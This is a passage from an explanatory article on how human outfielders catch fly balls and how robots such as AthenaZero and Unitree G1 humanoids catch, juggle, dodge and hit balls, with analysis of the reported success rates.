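That isn't conclusive, since a fielder who predicts might also watch the ball in order to check the prediction.

### Tests with impossible balls

All three accounts predict that a fielder will reach an ordinary fly ball by a similar path, so watching real games can't easily show which account is right. Virtual reality lets researchers show players balls that break the laws of physics. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight and recorded how players ran. The players were eight men and four women, all experienced, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

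A player who had predicted the landing place from the first part of the flight should keep running towards it, while one who was cancelling optical acceleration should speed up or slow down as soon as the ball's apparent climb changed. The players' movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation and conflicted with both the linear optical trajectory theory and trajectory prediction. Warren concluded that fielders only need to track one optical variable and don't have to do heavy mental computation.

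People often explain Moravec's paradox by saying that skills that feel effortless require an enormous amount of computation that people don't notice. If Warren is right, deciding where to run is an exception, because it requires little calculation once the eyes have found the ball and measured its angle. Most of the unnoticed computation would then go into seeing the ball and controlling the body.

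Some researchers, however, question whether a ball that suddenly changes course in a headset reveals much about how fielders run for a real one, particularly since outdoor experiments have supported LOT. The test is also stronger evidence against a single fixed prediction than against predictions that are updated. Brenner and Smeets (2018), in *Continuously updating one's predictions underlies successful interception*, argue that people constantly revise their predictions as new information arrives. A fielder who did so would also respond to a change in mid-flight.

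In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) designed a test that such a fielder should fail in a recognizable way. Their model estimates the ball's distance from its apparent size and the real size of such balls. It combines this distance with the ball's apparent motion to get its speed, then uses gravity to work out when and where the ball will land. The model repeats the calculation as the fielder runs.

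Such a fielder assumes that gravity has its normal strength. Suppose a virtual ball is 40 metres away and will land at the fielder's feet after 3.5 seconds, but gravity is 10% weaker than on Earth. The fielder will expect the ball to land after about 3.15 seconds. At a horizontal speed of 11.4 metres per second, it would then land 4 metres short, so the fielder will start by running forward. A fielder who uses OAC won't make this error, because the tangent rises at a constant rate at the landing place whatever the strength of gravity.

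Aguado and López-Moliner gave 12 people 900 virtual balls each, with gravity at its normal strength or 10% above or below it, and analysed the results from 11 of them. The participants' paths, speeds and judgements of when the ball would land fitted the predictive model well, which favoured prediction over OAC.

The two virtual-reality experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. In the later one, the ball always landed 3 metres from where the participant started, and it disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Participants had to press a button at the moment they thought it would land, without feedback on whether they were right. This requires some prediction, which an experienced player needs less when running a long way for a ball that stays in view. Fielders may well do both, steering by the ball's angle for most of the run and predicting when they can't see it or have no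 time left to correct.

OAC also can't be used to judge whether a ball is catchable, because its rule describes how to run but not whether the fielder is fast enough to get there. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, examined whether the rule could be extended to include a fielder's top speed and acceleration, and concluded that people don't judge catchability that way. Fielders must use some other information to decide when to give up.

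### When a simple rule is the best policy

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, argue that the two sides of the dispute, heuristics such as OAC and proper planning, are compatible. They asked what a perfect planner would do with a person's limitations, whereas researchers had previously treated such heuristics as simpler substitutes for planning.

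They modelled catching as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task in which an agent chooses a series of actions without full knowledge of its situation. The simulated catcher sees the ball imprecisely and with a delay, and doesn't move exactly as planned. The researchers then used optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best sequence of actions, to calculate how it should move. They didn't build any of the heuristics into the model.

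When the catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball, the best plan produced the patterns that the heuristics describe. For example, the tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, although the catcher was not aiming for this. When the flight was short compared with the catcher's reaction time, the best plan was to predict where the ball would go. A steadily rising tangent is therefore weak evidence that a fielder lacks an internal model of the ball's flight, since a planner with such a model can produce the same pattern.

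The argument shows what an ideal catcher would do under certain assumptions, but not that a fielder's brain performs the calculation. A fielder might behave the same way by following a simple rule that happens to be nearly optimal, learned over years of practice by keeping whatever worked.

*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) reaches a related result for a simpler task, which has an exact solution because the target moves in a straight line at constant speed. If the main concern is to limit effort, the best policy is to predict where the target will be and head there. The more heavily the pursuer is penalized for being far from the target along the way, the closer the best policy comes to chasing the target itself.

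The same reasoning applies to machines, whose limitations differ from a person's. AthenaZero, a robot that catches baseballs, predicts the ball's trajectory. This is unsurprising, because a robot that stands in one place doesn't have to guide a run toward the ball, and accurate cameras and a fast computer make prediction easy.

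## AthenaZero, a robot that catches baseballs

### Catching robots since 1991

Robots have caught moving objects since at least 1991, when Barbara Hove and Jean-Jacques Slotine published experiments in which a robot moved its hand along with the incoming object, a technique engineers call velocity matching. If a ball arrives at 5 metres per second and the hand retreats at 4, they meet at only 1 metre per second, which softens the impact and gives the fingers more time to close. *ATHENAZERO* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes velocity matching as the most common way for a catching robot to soften the impact.

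The German Aerospace Center built a series of catching robots between 2001 and 2011. *Catch, Throw, Repeat* (Lippert, Ploeger and colleagues, 2026) discusses the later ones alongside other work in the field. The 2010 robot was a fixed arm with a hand. It caught balls without matching the hand's velocity to the ball's, and cameras around it tracked the ball. The 2011 robot was a mobile humanoid with fingered hands. In 2014, Kim, Shukla and Billard used motion capture to catch objects in flight with a fingered robot hand. Their program searched for the best catching point within the arm's reach, whereas simpler programs make the arm catch the ball wherever its path crosses a fixed imaginary plane.

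Two Japanese groups worked with very fast cameras. *Juggling two balls with one hand & fast vision* (Payne, 2012) reports that a three-fingered hand at Chiba University juggled two balls using a vision system that took 500 pictures per second. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Toward the Dream of a Baseball Android* (2014), the Ishikawa Watanabe Laboratory had separate robots for throwing, tracking, batting, running and catching, but had yet to combine these skills in one machine.

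The Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built AthenaZero to throw, catch and bat with the same body, and first showed it in public in November 2025. According to Digitec's *Throwing, catching, hitting*, the journal *Science Robotics* published the results in September 2026. The robot is about 1.6 metres tall and has one joint in its torso, seven joints in each arm, and three fingers on each hand.

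### One catch, step by step

If another AthenaZero throws a baseball at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour) from 7.3 metres away, the ball arrives 0.54 seconds later.

Infrared cameras around the room track reflective tape on the ball and measure its position 240 times per second, or once every 5.6 centimetres of flight. If air drag is small, the ball's position after t seconds is

p = p<sub>0</sub> + v<sub>0</sub>t + gt<sup>2</sup>/2

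where p<sub>0</sub> is its starting position, v<sub>0</sub> its starting velocity and g the downward acceleration due to gravity. Gravity is known, so the program only has to find the starting position and velocity that best fit the measurements. Morgan and colleagues say this takes at least three measured positions.

Three positions of the ball are enough to start moving the arm, but too few to place the hand accurately. For a similar camera system, Lippert and colleagues assume horizontal measurement errors of about 2 millimetres. With errors of that size, a path fitted to three positions would typically miss the ball's arrival point by about 18 centimetres. After a tenth of a second, the program would have 25 positions, and the typical error would be less than a centimetre. The program therefore keeps updating its prediction while the arm is moving.

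AthenaZero predicts the ball's arrival time to within about 10 milliseconds. The ball travels 13 centimetres in that time, so the exact moment of contact is still uncertain.

The program then works out which joint angles would put the hand in the ball's path. Six numbers describe a hand's position and orientation, and the arm has seven joints, so it can usually reach the same place in many postures. People can do this too by swinging an elbow while the hand stays still. The program favours postures in which the arm gives way easily when something hits the hand. The arm has at most 0.4 seconds to get into position.

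As the arm moves toward the catch, the motors hold it stiffly to its planned path. Shortly before the predicted contact, the controller makes the arm soft in the direction the ball is travelling but keeps it stiff sideways. The hand can still follow late corrections to the prediction, and it gives like a spring when the ball arrives.

Morgan and colleagues did not use velocity matching because it is impractical with fast balls. To reach 13.4 metres per second in a tenth of a second and stop in another tenth, a hand would have to travel about 1.3 metres, roughly twice the length of AthenaZero's arm. Matching only part of the ball's speed would take less room but soften the impact less.

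Engineers gave the catching program the physics of a flying ball and a carefully measured model of the arm instead of having it learn from examples. They used a trained model only to correct the robot's batting. Asking whether AthenaZero needed more practice than a child to learn to catch therefore makes little sense.

### Effective mass and gears

An arm's effective mass is the mass that an object striking it appears to meet. It depends on the arm's posture and on where and from what direction the object hits. For example, an outstretched hand is much harder to push straight towards the shoulder than sideways.

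Motors can add far more to effective mass than their weight suggests. Suppose that a gear makes the motor turn N times for each turn of the joint. When a ball pushes the joint, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) has to speed up N times as much as the joint does, which takes N times the torque at the motor. The gear multiplies that torque by N again between the motor and the joint. A rotor with inertia I therefore resists motion at the joint as if its inertia were

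N × N × I = N<sup>2</sup>I

Most laboratories buy research arms with gear ratios of 80 to 1 or more, which multiply the rotor's inertia by at least 6,400. Most of AthenaZero's arm joints have a ratio of 5 to 1, which multiplies the inertia by 25.

The real advantage is much smaller than these numbers suggest, because a motor with little gearing needs a bigger rotor to be equally strong. Morgan and colleagues note that the two effects cancel out in an idealized calculation for motors of the same mass. In practice, low gearing still helps because gears add mass, inertia and friction. The team also moved heavy parts closer to the body. For instance, the finger motors are in the torso and pull on the fingers through cables 1.8 metres long.

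To measure effective mass, the team swung a 1-kilogram pendulum into the side of the robot's wrist and then did the same to a Franka Research 3, a common research arm. They divided the impulse (the force added up over the time of contact) by the speed at which the wrist moved away:

| Arm | Impulse (newton-seconds) | Speed of the wrist (metres per second) | Effective mass (kilograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
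| AthenaZero | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Franka Research 3 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

In five trials with each arm, the pendulum kept moving forward after it hit AthenaZero but bounced back off the Franka arm.

Morgan and colleagues say AthenaZero's effective mass is about a tenth that of conventional arms, based on calculations for one direction of impact. Measurements in a different direction showed only a fourfold difference. A post by the RAI Institute gives 3.97 kilograms for AthenaZero's wrist, 29.21 for the Franka arm and 2.76 for a person, so AthenaZero's figure is about a seventh of the Franka arm's and somewhat higher than a person's.

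A light arm can get to the ball sooner, but it reduces the first blow less than one might expect. Tassi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *IMA-Catcher*, give a simplified formula for the impulse when an object hits a robot:

impulse = (1 + e)v / (1/m<sub>arm</sub> + 1/m<sub>ball</sub>)

Here v is the speed at which the ball and arm meet, and e is the bounciness of the contact, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect bounce. For a 145-gram baseball at 13.4 metres per second and no bounce, the measured effective masses give an impulse of 1.65 newton-seconds for AthenaZero and 1.86 for the Franka arm. AthenaZero's impulse is only 11% smaller because both arms have a much larger effective mass than the ball. Morgan and colleagues write that the arm's effective mass is similar to a baseball's in many catching postures, but the 0.83 kilograms they measured is nearly six times the mass of a baseball.

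The two arms differ more in how they move after the impact. In the same calculation, the ball pushes AthenaZero's hand back at about 2 metres per second and the Franka's at less than 0.6. A hand that moves back faster can slow the ball over a longer distance, as a skilled catcher's hands do. These figures are a rough guide, since the team hit the wrist from the side but a baseball lands in the palm.

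Software can't easily make up for a heavy arm. Tassi and colleagues point out that an impact lasts only a few milliseconds, so the stiffness that a controller sets has no effect on the initial force. The stiffness matters only afterwards, when the arm has to absorb the remaining energy without throwing the ball back out.

AthenaZero's low gearing also has drawbacks, which may make a robot designed for catching a poor choice for welding. Its motors overheat if it holds more than 2 kilograms at arm's length for long. It is also less precise than a conventional arm. With a load of 1.8 kilograms, its hand was off target by an average of 12 millimetres.

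### How well it catches

AthenaZero reliably caught baseballs travelling at up to 13.4 metres per second from 7.3 metres away if they came within reach of its arm. It also made isolated catches at up to 18.3 metres per second, which left it 0.398 seconds to react. Morgan and colleagues report that the robot hit 27 of 33 balls when batting. They give no success rate for catching, so their word "reliable" can't be compared with a child's error rate.

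At higher speeds, the robot mostly failed because the ball bounced out of the palm before the fingers closed, which takes about 80 milliseconds. If the fingers start closing when the ball touches the palm, a ball that bounces away at just 1 metre per second will be 8 centimetres away, more than its own diameter, by the time they have closed. Morgan and colleagues attribute the problem to limits on how strongly the controller can damp the arm's motion without making it unstable. Many five-year-olds also get their hands to the right place but fail to close them on the ball.

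The team also had AthenaZero play catch, which requires it to throw the ball back. Two of the robots managed up to 8 throws in a row at about 13.4 metres per second. When a person replaced one of the robots, the longest run was 12 throws. This longer run is weak evidence that the robot handles human throws well, because a skilled partner can aim for its glove and reach for its bad throws, and RAI Institute's *A Dynamic Robot That Can Throw, Catch, and Hit a Baseball* (2025) describes the human partners as skilled.

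Runs between robots often ended because of trouble after the catch. The robot has to find the ball in its glove with the other hand and take it out, and if it grips the ball slightly askew, the next throw goes off target. About 11 seconds pass between a catch and the next throw, which is longer than two children playing catch would usually wait. Morgan and colleagues say that the robots played at a human-level cadence, but this is true only of the catch itself.

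The balls thrown to AthenaZero were much harder to catch than those in most tests of children. They arrived in 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for the gently tossed tennis ball in the previous section, and carried about 18 times as much energy. AthenaZero very probably catches balls within its reach better than a typical six-year-old could. A ten-year-old who plays baseball would be a closer match, but no one appears to have tested a child and the robot on the same throws.

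### The 103-mile-per-hour fastball

Morgan and colleagues also compare AthenaZero's fastest catch with a professional pitch. The pitcher's mound is 18.4 metres from home plate, and a ball that covers this distance in 0.398 seconds travels at 46.1 metres per second. The RAI Institute likens the robot's catch to catching a 103-mile-per-hour fastball.

The two balls give the robot the same time to react, but they differ in other ways:

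| | AthenaZero's fastest catch | The equivalent pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 7.3 metres | 18.4 metres |
| Speed | 18.3 metres per second | 46.1 metres per second |
| Time in the air | 0.40 seconds | 0.40 seconds |
| Momentum | 2.7 kilogram-metres per second | 6.7 kilogram-metres per second |
| Energy | 24 joules | 154 joules |
| Time to travel 10 centimetres | 5.5 milliseconds | 2.2 milliseconds |

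The comparison is reasonable for tracking the ball and moving the arm, since the cameras would measure either ball about the same number of times and the arm would have as long to get into place. But AthenaZero's main difficulty at 18.3 metres per second was keeping the ball in its hand. The pitch would be harder to hold because it carries 2.5 times the momentum and more than 6 times the energy of a ball at that speed, so the robot would very likely drop it even if its hand were in exactly the right place.

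The headline of Infobae's *Video muestra en acción al robot beisbolista definitivo* (2026) says that AthenaZero throws, catches and bats like a professional, but the article explains that the experiments were meant to demonstrate the potential of the mechanical design. *Robot gioca a baseball quasi come un essere umano* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, says the robot comes close to human performance in some of the tasks. That is fair for throwing, since its fastest throw (30.8 metres per second, with a tennis ball) is close to the speed of a high school pitcher's. Whether it is fair for catching depends on which people the robot is compared with.

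### Juggling with a human partner

Lippert and colleagues' juggling study, from July 2026, reports a success rate for catching a person's throws, which AthenaZero's tests lack. Eight jugglers stood in front of a robot arm and exchanged balls with it, each side using one hand. All could juggle three balls for at least a minute, but none had juggled with a robot before.

The robot caught the balls in a funnel 17 centimetres wide. A funnel has no fingers to close, so the robot avoided AthenaZero's main problem. The balls were also easier to hold on to because they absorbed much of the impact and arrived more slowly. A ball that falls 2 metres, about the height of these throws, reaches roughly 6 metres per second.

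The robot updated its plan up to about 20 times per second until the ball landed, then made the return throw without further corrections. Its hand was meant to be still when the ball arrived. Lippert and colleagues found that a still hand tolerated small timing errors better than one that matched the ball's velocity, so both robots wait for the ball.

A cycle counted as successful if the ball went from the person to the robot and back without a drop:

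| Balls in play | Successful cycles | Range among the eight jugglers | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.2% | 72.5% to 100% | 40 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 75% to 92% | 35 |
| 3 | 75.1% | 63.3% to 80.3% | 20 |

One juggler completed all 40 scored single-ball cycles without a drop. At the average success rate, a run of 40 would happen about once in 240 tries, so this juggler was probably an unusually consistent thrower. The rates count a person's bad throws as failures, so they measure the robot and the person together. In a separate trial, the robot and its partner reached 70 cycles before the person threw a ball out of reach.

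The three-ball results are a large improvement on earlier work. In 2012, Kober, Glisson and Mistry's robot made at most four catches in a row while sharing three balls with a person. All eight jugglers beat this within ten minutes.

The robot's individual catches were dependable, but with two or three balls, most failures came from balls hitting each other in the air. Lippert and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the balls could pass through one another, and the robot succeeded more often. Human partners reduce collisions by settling on where each of them will throw from and aim. The robot doesn't consider where the other balls are when it plans a throw, so avoiding collisions is mostly up to the person.

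The juggling robot also relied on outside cameras to track the balls. Each ball was wrapped in reflective tape, and eight motion capture cameras measured its position 125 times per second. Lippert and colleagues say their planning method could work with ordinary cameras, but leave this to future research.

### A fixed base and borrowed eyes

AthenaZero stands on a fixed base and its arm reaches about 0.7 metres from the shoulder, so it can't reach a throw that goes a couple of metres to one side. A child could take a few steps and might still catch it. The fielders in the previous section had to run many metres before they could use their hands, and AthenaZero does not attempt that part of the task.

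Other robots have also followed fast objects while moving their bodies. Lippert and colleagues cite several that caught objects from wheeled or four-legged bases. Live Science's *Scientists taught an AI-powered 'robot dog' how to play badminton against humans* describes a four-legged robot that follows the shuttlecock with its own camera, moves across the court to reach it, and keeps up rallies of up to 10 shots. However, this robot only has to hit the shuttlecock, not hold on to it.

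In the baseball trials, AthenaZero also relied on external cameras rather than its own. The RAI Institute's review of its work in 2025 confirms that motion capture supplied the perception for throwing, catching and batting. The motion-capture cameras gave the robot the ball's position in three dimensions, so it never had to find a small white object against a cluttered background or judge its distance. The robot's shiny surfaces and loose cables sometimes interfered with the tracking.

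AthenaZero can also work without the outside cameras used in those trials. In a later demonstration, which Digitec dates to May 2026, it juggled with its bare hands using onboard vision. The RAI Institute says the robot learned the basic three-ball pattern in less than 10 minutes of practice on the real hardware. But a juggling robot throws the balls itself, so it can predict roughly where each one will go, and the balls stay close to its body. A baseball thrown by someone else starts several metres away, and the robot has to work out its speed and angle from camera images.

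## A humanoid that catches unfamiliar objects with one camera

AthenaZero caught baseballs, which all have the same size, weight and shape, while cameras around the room tracked each ball. A child playing indoors has only her own eyes, and may have to catch a soft toy and then a bag of crisps. In *Catch It All!*, Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested a robot under conditions closer to the child's. The robot has one onboard camera and catches some objects that were not in its training, but it misses or drops most of them.

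### A seated robot with a light hand

The team, mostly from the University of California San Diego, used a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot sat during the tests, so it didn't have to balance or step. Its stereo camera has two lenses and estimates distance from the difference between their pictures. A vision program finds the object in those pictures and passes its position and rough dimensions to the program that moves the arm.

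The hand has 20 joints and weighs 600 grams. The team printed a hollow carbon-fibre palm for it because the arm can carry only about 3 kilograms. Some joints near the wrist can produce only 5 newton-metres of torque, roughly enough to hold a 5-kilogram weight 10 centimetres from the joint. The arm therefore has much less strength to spare for a sudden correction than a heavy industrial arm.

### A teacher with perfect information

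A program called a policy moves the arm by turning the robot's measurements into movement commands 50 times per second. The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It starts with more or less random movements, the simulator scores each attempt, and training makes the movements that led to higher scores more likely.

The researchers then ran the finished policy on the physical robot without further training, which roboticists call sim-to-real transfer. A simulator can run thousands of tosses at once without breaking anything, but any error in its physics carries over to the robot. To make the policy less dependent on exact conditions, the team randomly varied the objects' mass, size, friction and bounciness, the system's delays, and gravity in simulation.

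The choice of score matters a great deal. The most important part of this one was

exp(−10(d − r))

where d is the distance in metres from the object's centre to the farthest fingertip, and r is the object's approximate radius. If the farthest fingertip is 20 centimetres from the surface, the score is 0.14. At 5 centimetres it is 0.61, and at 1 centimetre 0.90. The policy therefore earns something for every bit of progress in closing the hand. When the team instead rewarded only contact between the hand and the object, underhand success in simulation was 9.0%, compared with 79.5% for the distance score.

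The policy that reached 79.5% received the object's exact position, which is available in the simulator but which no camera can supply. Shukla and colleagues used it as a teacher for a second policy, the student, whose position readings were noisy and disappeared whenever the object left the camera's view. The student also received the readings from the past second, which indicate how the object is moving.

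The student controlled the simulated arm during its training. At each step, the teacher computed its own command from the exact position, and training moved the student's command closer to the teacher's. Because the student was in control, training corrected it in the situations its own mistakes led to.

The team also tried to skip the teacher and apply reinforcement learning directly to the noisy readings. They tested all three policies in the simulator used for training and in another one with different contact physics:

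| Policy | Underhand | Overhand | Underhand, other simulator | Overhand, other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, exact positions | 79.5% | 60.0% | 81.6% | 22.1% |
| Student, noisy readings | 54.4% | 49.4% | 56.3% | 37.0% |
| No teacher, noisy readings | 2.2% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Shukla and colleagues attribute the near-total failure without a teacher to the noise and missing readings, which make it hard for a policy to learn good movements by trial and error. A catch needs a long series of correct commands. If the readings put the object in the wrong place, even a well-timed grasp misses and earns little reward, so training has almost no successes to build on. The student avoids this problem because the teacher gives it a correct command at every step.

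The team first capped the simulated motors' torque at the real motors' limits, then gradually relaxed the cap to twice that while increasing the penalty for exceeding the limits. The policy thus learned to stay within the limits without a cap, as it must on the real robot, whose software has none. A teacher trained without this gradual change did nearly as well on underhand throws in the first simulator (75.2%) but managed only 43.8% in the other one.

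### Thirty-six tosses in each style

In the physical test, a person tossed the robot nine objects it had not trained on. The person tossed each object four times in each style: once from 1 to 1.4 metres, twice from 1.4 to 1.8 metres and once from farther away.

| Objects | Caught underhand | Caught overhand |
|---|---|---|
| Soft (panda, turtle, sandbag) | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Deformable (bag of crisps, strawberry, pineapple) | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
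| Bouncy (bowl, ellipsoid, bear) | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| All nine | 14 of 36 (38.9%) | 13 of 36 (36.1%) |

With so few tosses, the true rates could be quite different from the observed ones. A 95% confidence interval for 14 catches out of 36 runs from about 25% to 55%. It would be wider if the robot finds some objects much easier than others, because we learn less from four tosses of the same panda than from tosses of four different toys. The differences between the rows mean very little, since three catches out of 12 are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 53%, and six out of 12 with one from 25% to 75%.

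In simulation, where there were enough attempts to compare kinds of object, the student's success fell by about 5% on irregular shapes that were not in its training and by about 20% on long objects that spun quickly. The policy receives an object's position and dimensions but not its orientation. A long object turning end over end may meet the hand side-on or tip-first, which require different grasps.

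The simulations also show roughly why catches fail. The teacher failed on about 20% of underhand tosses even though it was given the object's exact position, so better vision would not have helped with those. Replacing exact positions with camera-like readings lowered the success rate by another 25 percentage points. The physical robot's success rate was about 15 points lower still, but it is so uncertain that the true drop may be much smaller or larger.

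### A person controlling the same kind of robot

Shukla and colleagues also had an expert try to catch objects by remote control, and the expert caught 3 of 44. The expert can presumably catch in person, but the remote-control system sent commands only 15 times per second, so a half-second toss allowed seven or eight, compared with 25 for the policy. The system also had a long delay.

Delay alone can make a robot miss a catch. In *Reflex*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affects a simulated G1 that catches boxes. The robot caught 88% of them with no added delay, 73% with 60 milliseconds of added delay, 32% with 120 and 20% with 160. Their physical robot typically took about 69 milliseconds to get from the camera's exposure to the resulting command, before the motors had begun to move.

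Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) quotes the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who says that anyone who blames the hardware is making excuses. His evidence is that current robots are very capable when a person operates them remotely. That may be true of tasks the operator can do slowly, such as coring an apple, but the operator's 3 catches out of 44 show that it isn't true of every fast task. We can't tell from that result how much of the trouble came from the arm and how much from the remote link. The policy did much better, so the arm and hand can catch more than the operator managed. But the operator's failures had little to do with human intelligence, and a robot's failures may also have causes outside its program for seeing and planning.

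### Catching boxes while standing

The seated robot can only catch objects that come within reach of its arm. Jia and colleagues' G1 stands, steps into the path of a thrown cardboard box and traps it between its forearms and chest. Two-year-olds trap balls in much the same way, although this is also a sensible way for an adult to catch a box 31 centimetres wide. The robot uses its own camera, and the team again trained the camera-based policy using another policy that had access to more information.

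The researchers also gave three people the same task, which is unusual in this field. The participants stood with their arms relaxed until the thrower released the box. A catch counted for the robot only if it held the box steadily at its chest for 0.6 seconds.

| Box and distance | Robot (20 throws per row) | People (60 throws per row) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular box, 2.5 metres | 65% | 85% |
| Regular box, 5 metres | 40% | 68% |
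| Regular box, 7 metres | 15% | 28% |
| Small box, about 2.5 metres | 20% | 75% |
| Large box, about 2.5 metres | 45% | 78% |
| 2-kilogram box, about 2.5 metres | 30% | 77% |

At 2.5 metres, the robot's success rate with the regular box was 76% of the people's. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 54% to 107%, so the test can't rule out that the robot was equally good. The people were clearly better with small boxes. The robot's controller doesn't use the box's size, and in simulation it often stopped small boxes near its chest but then failed to hold them. AthenaZero also lost its fastest balls after getting its hand to the right place.

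When the robot moves, its camera moves too, which makes seeing harder. When Jia and colleagues withheld information about the camera's movement, simulated success fell by 10 percentage points for throws straight at the robot and by 23 for throws 60 centimetres to one side. Withholding past pictures reduced it by 36 and 40 points for the same throws, because a single picture doesn't show which way a box is moving.

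### Dodgeball and tennis

Dodging a ball tests the fast whole-body movement that catching requires, without the grasp. In *Humanoid Dodgeball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) threw a ball 24 centimetres wide at a humanoid called the PM01, from various directions and at 3 to 10 metres per second. The robot dodged 22 of 30 throws. The ball hit it six times, mostly in the torso at over 8 metres per second, and it fell over twice while dodging. In one kind of failure, the robot stepped aside from a ball rolling at its feet but touched the ball with its swinging foot.

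Motion capture supplied the ball's position in that test, but other dodging robots work without it. Yang, Li and Ames (2026) report in *PAC-MAN* that a G1 with a camera on its head dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand from the front. A person first clicked on the ball in the camera picture so that a tracking program could follow it. The dodging policy then received only a 16-by-9-pixel picture of the ball's distance. Tian, An and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Agile Humanoid Dodgeball with Onboard Monocular Vision* that a robot with a single-lens camera on its torso succeeded in more than 85% of over 15 throws.

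The percentages are not a sound basis for ranking these robots. Zhang and colleagues retrained Yang and colleagues' method and tested it in simulation against their own, using the same throws and giving both methods exact ball positions. On throws that would arrive in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, their own method dodged 65% and Yang and colleagues' dodged 37%, although Yang and colleagues' robot had scored higher in the physical tests. The retrained version may not be the best possible version of Yang and colleagues' method, but the reversal suggests that the choice of throws affects the score as much as the choice of robot.

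The time available matters even more than the method. In the same simulations, Zhang and colleagues' policy for the G1 dodged 95% of balls when it had 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to react, but only 12% when it had less than 0.4. AthenaZero made its fastest catches with just under 0.4 seconds' warning, but it only had to move an arm.

Tennis also requires accurate contact with the ball. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, describe LATENT, a system that lets a G1 rally with a person. The team recorded five hours of separate strokes and steps by five amateur players. In simulation, a policy learned to combine these movements and to correct the wrist motion, which the recordings had not captured accurately enough.

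In the physical test, the robot returned 91% of balls into the opponent's court with its forehand and 78% with its backhand, which is consistent with 17 returns out of 20 overall. Some balls travelled at more than 15 metres per second, faster than the baseballs AthenaZero caught reliably. But a racket only has to touch the ball for a few milliseconds and doesn't have to stop it, and the robot relied on motion capture to locate both the ball and itself.

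The tennis results also show how much the transfer from simulation to a real robot depends on variation in training. When the team kept the simulated ball's bounce, mass and air drag fixed, the physical robot returned only 17% of forehands and 25% of backhands. When they left errors and delays out of the simulated measurements, it returned 50% of forehands and no backhands. These variants had even fewer attempts than the main test, but the drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

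### Running to a ball

An outfielder may run many metres before catching a ball, and no published humanoid appears to do this. Jia and colleagues' robot comes closest among the humanoid tests described here. When people threw boxes to either side of it, it caught 8 of 20, including one 90 centimetres to its right. In simulation, it caught 85% of boxes thrown straight at it but 36% of those landing 90 centimetres away.

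Robots with steadier bases have caught moving objects using their own cameras. Shukla and colleagues note that researchers have put nets on four-legged robots to make catching easier. The four-legged badminton robot adapts its posture and gait to the shuttlecock's path, according to *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (2025).

Humanoids can already walk to a ball on the ground. Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, trained a robot to approach a football, kick it towards a goal, find it again and repeat. Its success rate averaged 66.7% over five arrangements of ball and goal. In training, the policy received the ball's position only about ten times per second. This is enough for a still or slowly rolling ball, because the robot can step late and still reach it.

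A fly ball leaves much less room for error, and running shakes the camera. Tian and colleagues found that turning faster let their dodging robot search more of its surroundings but blurred the pictures, and the program sometimes lost track of the ball. A humanoid could use the fielder's rule of keeping the ball's apparent climb steady to decide which way to run, but it would have to measure that climb from a shaking camera.

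### Stairs and doors

A laboratory test usually repeats one task in one place. Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their companies' humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, answered "Not reliably". Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, didn't think the problem was totally solved.

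Much of the difficulty is in controlling force. The robot-learning researcher Pulkit Agrawal explains in the same article that robots are relatively stiff and heavy, so a small error in position can cause a large error in force when they touch something. Moving slowly helps, and Atlas handles car parts slowly even though it moves gracefully when it touches only the floor. A catching robot can't slow down because it has to reach the ball in time. AthenaZero's arm softens for the impact, but engineers have to know in advance what kind of contact to expect.

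Errors also add up when a task has several steps. In a separate series of 20 trials, Jia and colleagues had their robot catch a box, carry it almost 8 metres, hand it to a person and walk back. It caught the box 13 times, was still holding it after the walk 7 times, and completed all the steps 5 times. A child who catches a ball and then drops it while crossing the room has still made the catch, so catching scores are a poor guide to how useful a robot would be in a house.

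### Why there is no child's score to compare

The seated robot's score can't be compared directly with children's scores from other tests. The robot caught 39% of tosses, a figure between the South African scores for five-year-olds and six-year-olds, but those scores are the share of children who met a criterion. The children could also use both hands and caught an ordinary ball from several metres away, whereas the robot used one hand to catch objects such as a bag of crisps, mostly from less than 2 metres.

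Nobody appears to have tested children on the same tosses as any of these robots. Jia and colleagues' three human catchers allow a comparison with people catching boxes, but not with children.

To compare a child fairly with the seated robot, researchers would seat a child of a given age, let her use one hand, and toss her the same nine objects from the same distances, ideally with a machine that gives both identical tosses. If one really catches 40% and the other 60%, each would need about 95 tosses, far more than the robot's 36, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The child could improve over that many tosses while the robot's policy stays the same, so the researchers would need to report her early and later catches separately.

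## Estimating the brain's computing power from what it perceives

The seated robot's catching program trained and ran on one desktop workstation with a single graphics card. By a well-known estimate from the 1990s, a card like that is nearly as fast as a human brain, yet the robot missed or dropped most of the objects people tossed to it. Either the estimate is too low, or the robot lacks something other than computing speed.

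Hans Moravec thought computers were bad at perception largely because they were far too slow for it, so he used perception to estimate how fast they would have to be. He found the computing speed that matches one well-understood part of the visual system, then scaled it up to the whole brain.

### From a retina to a brain

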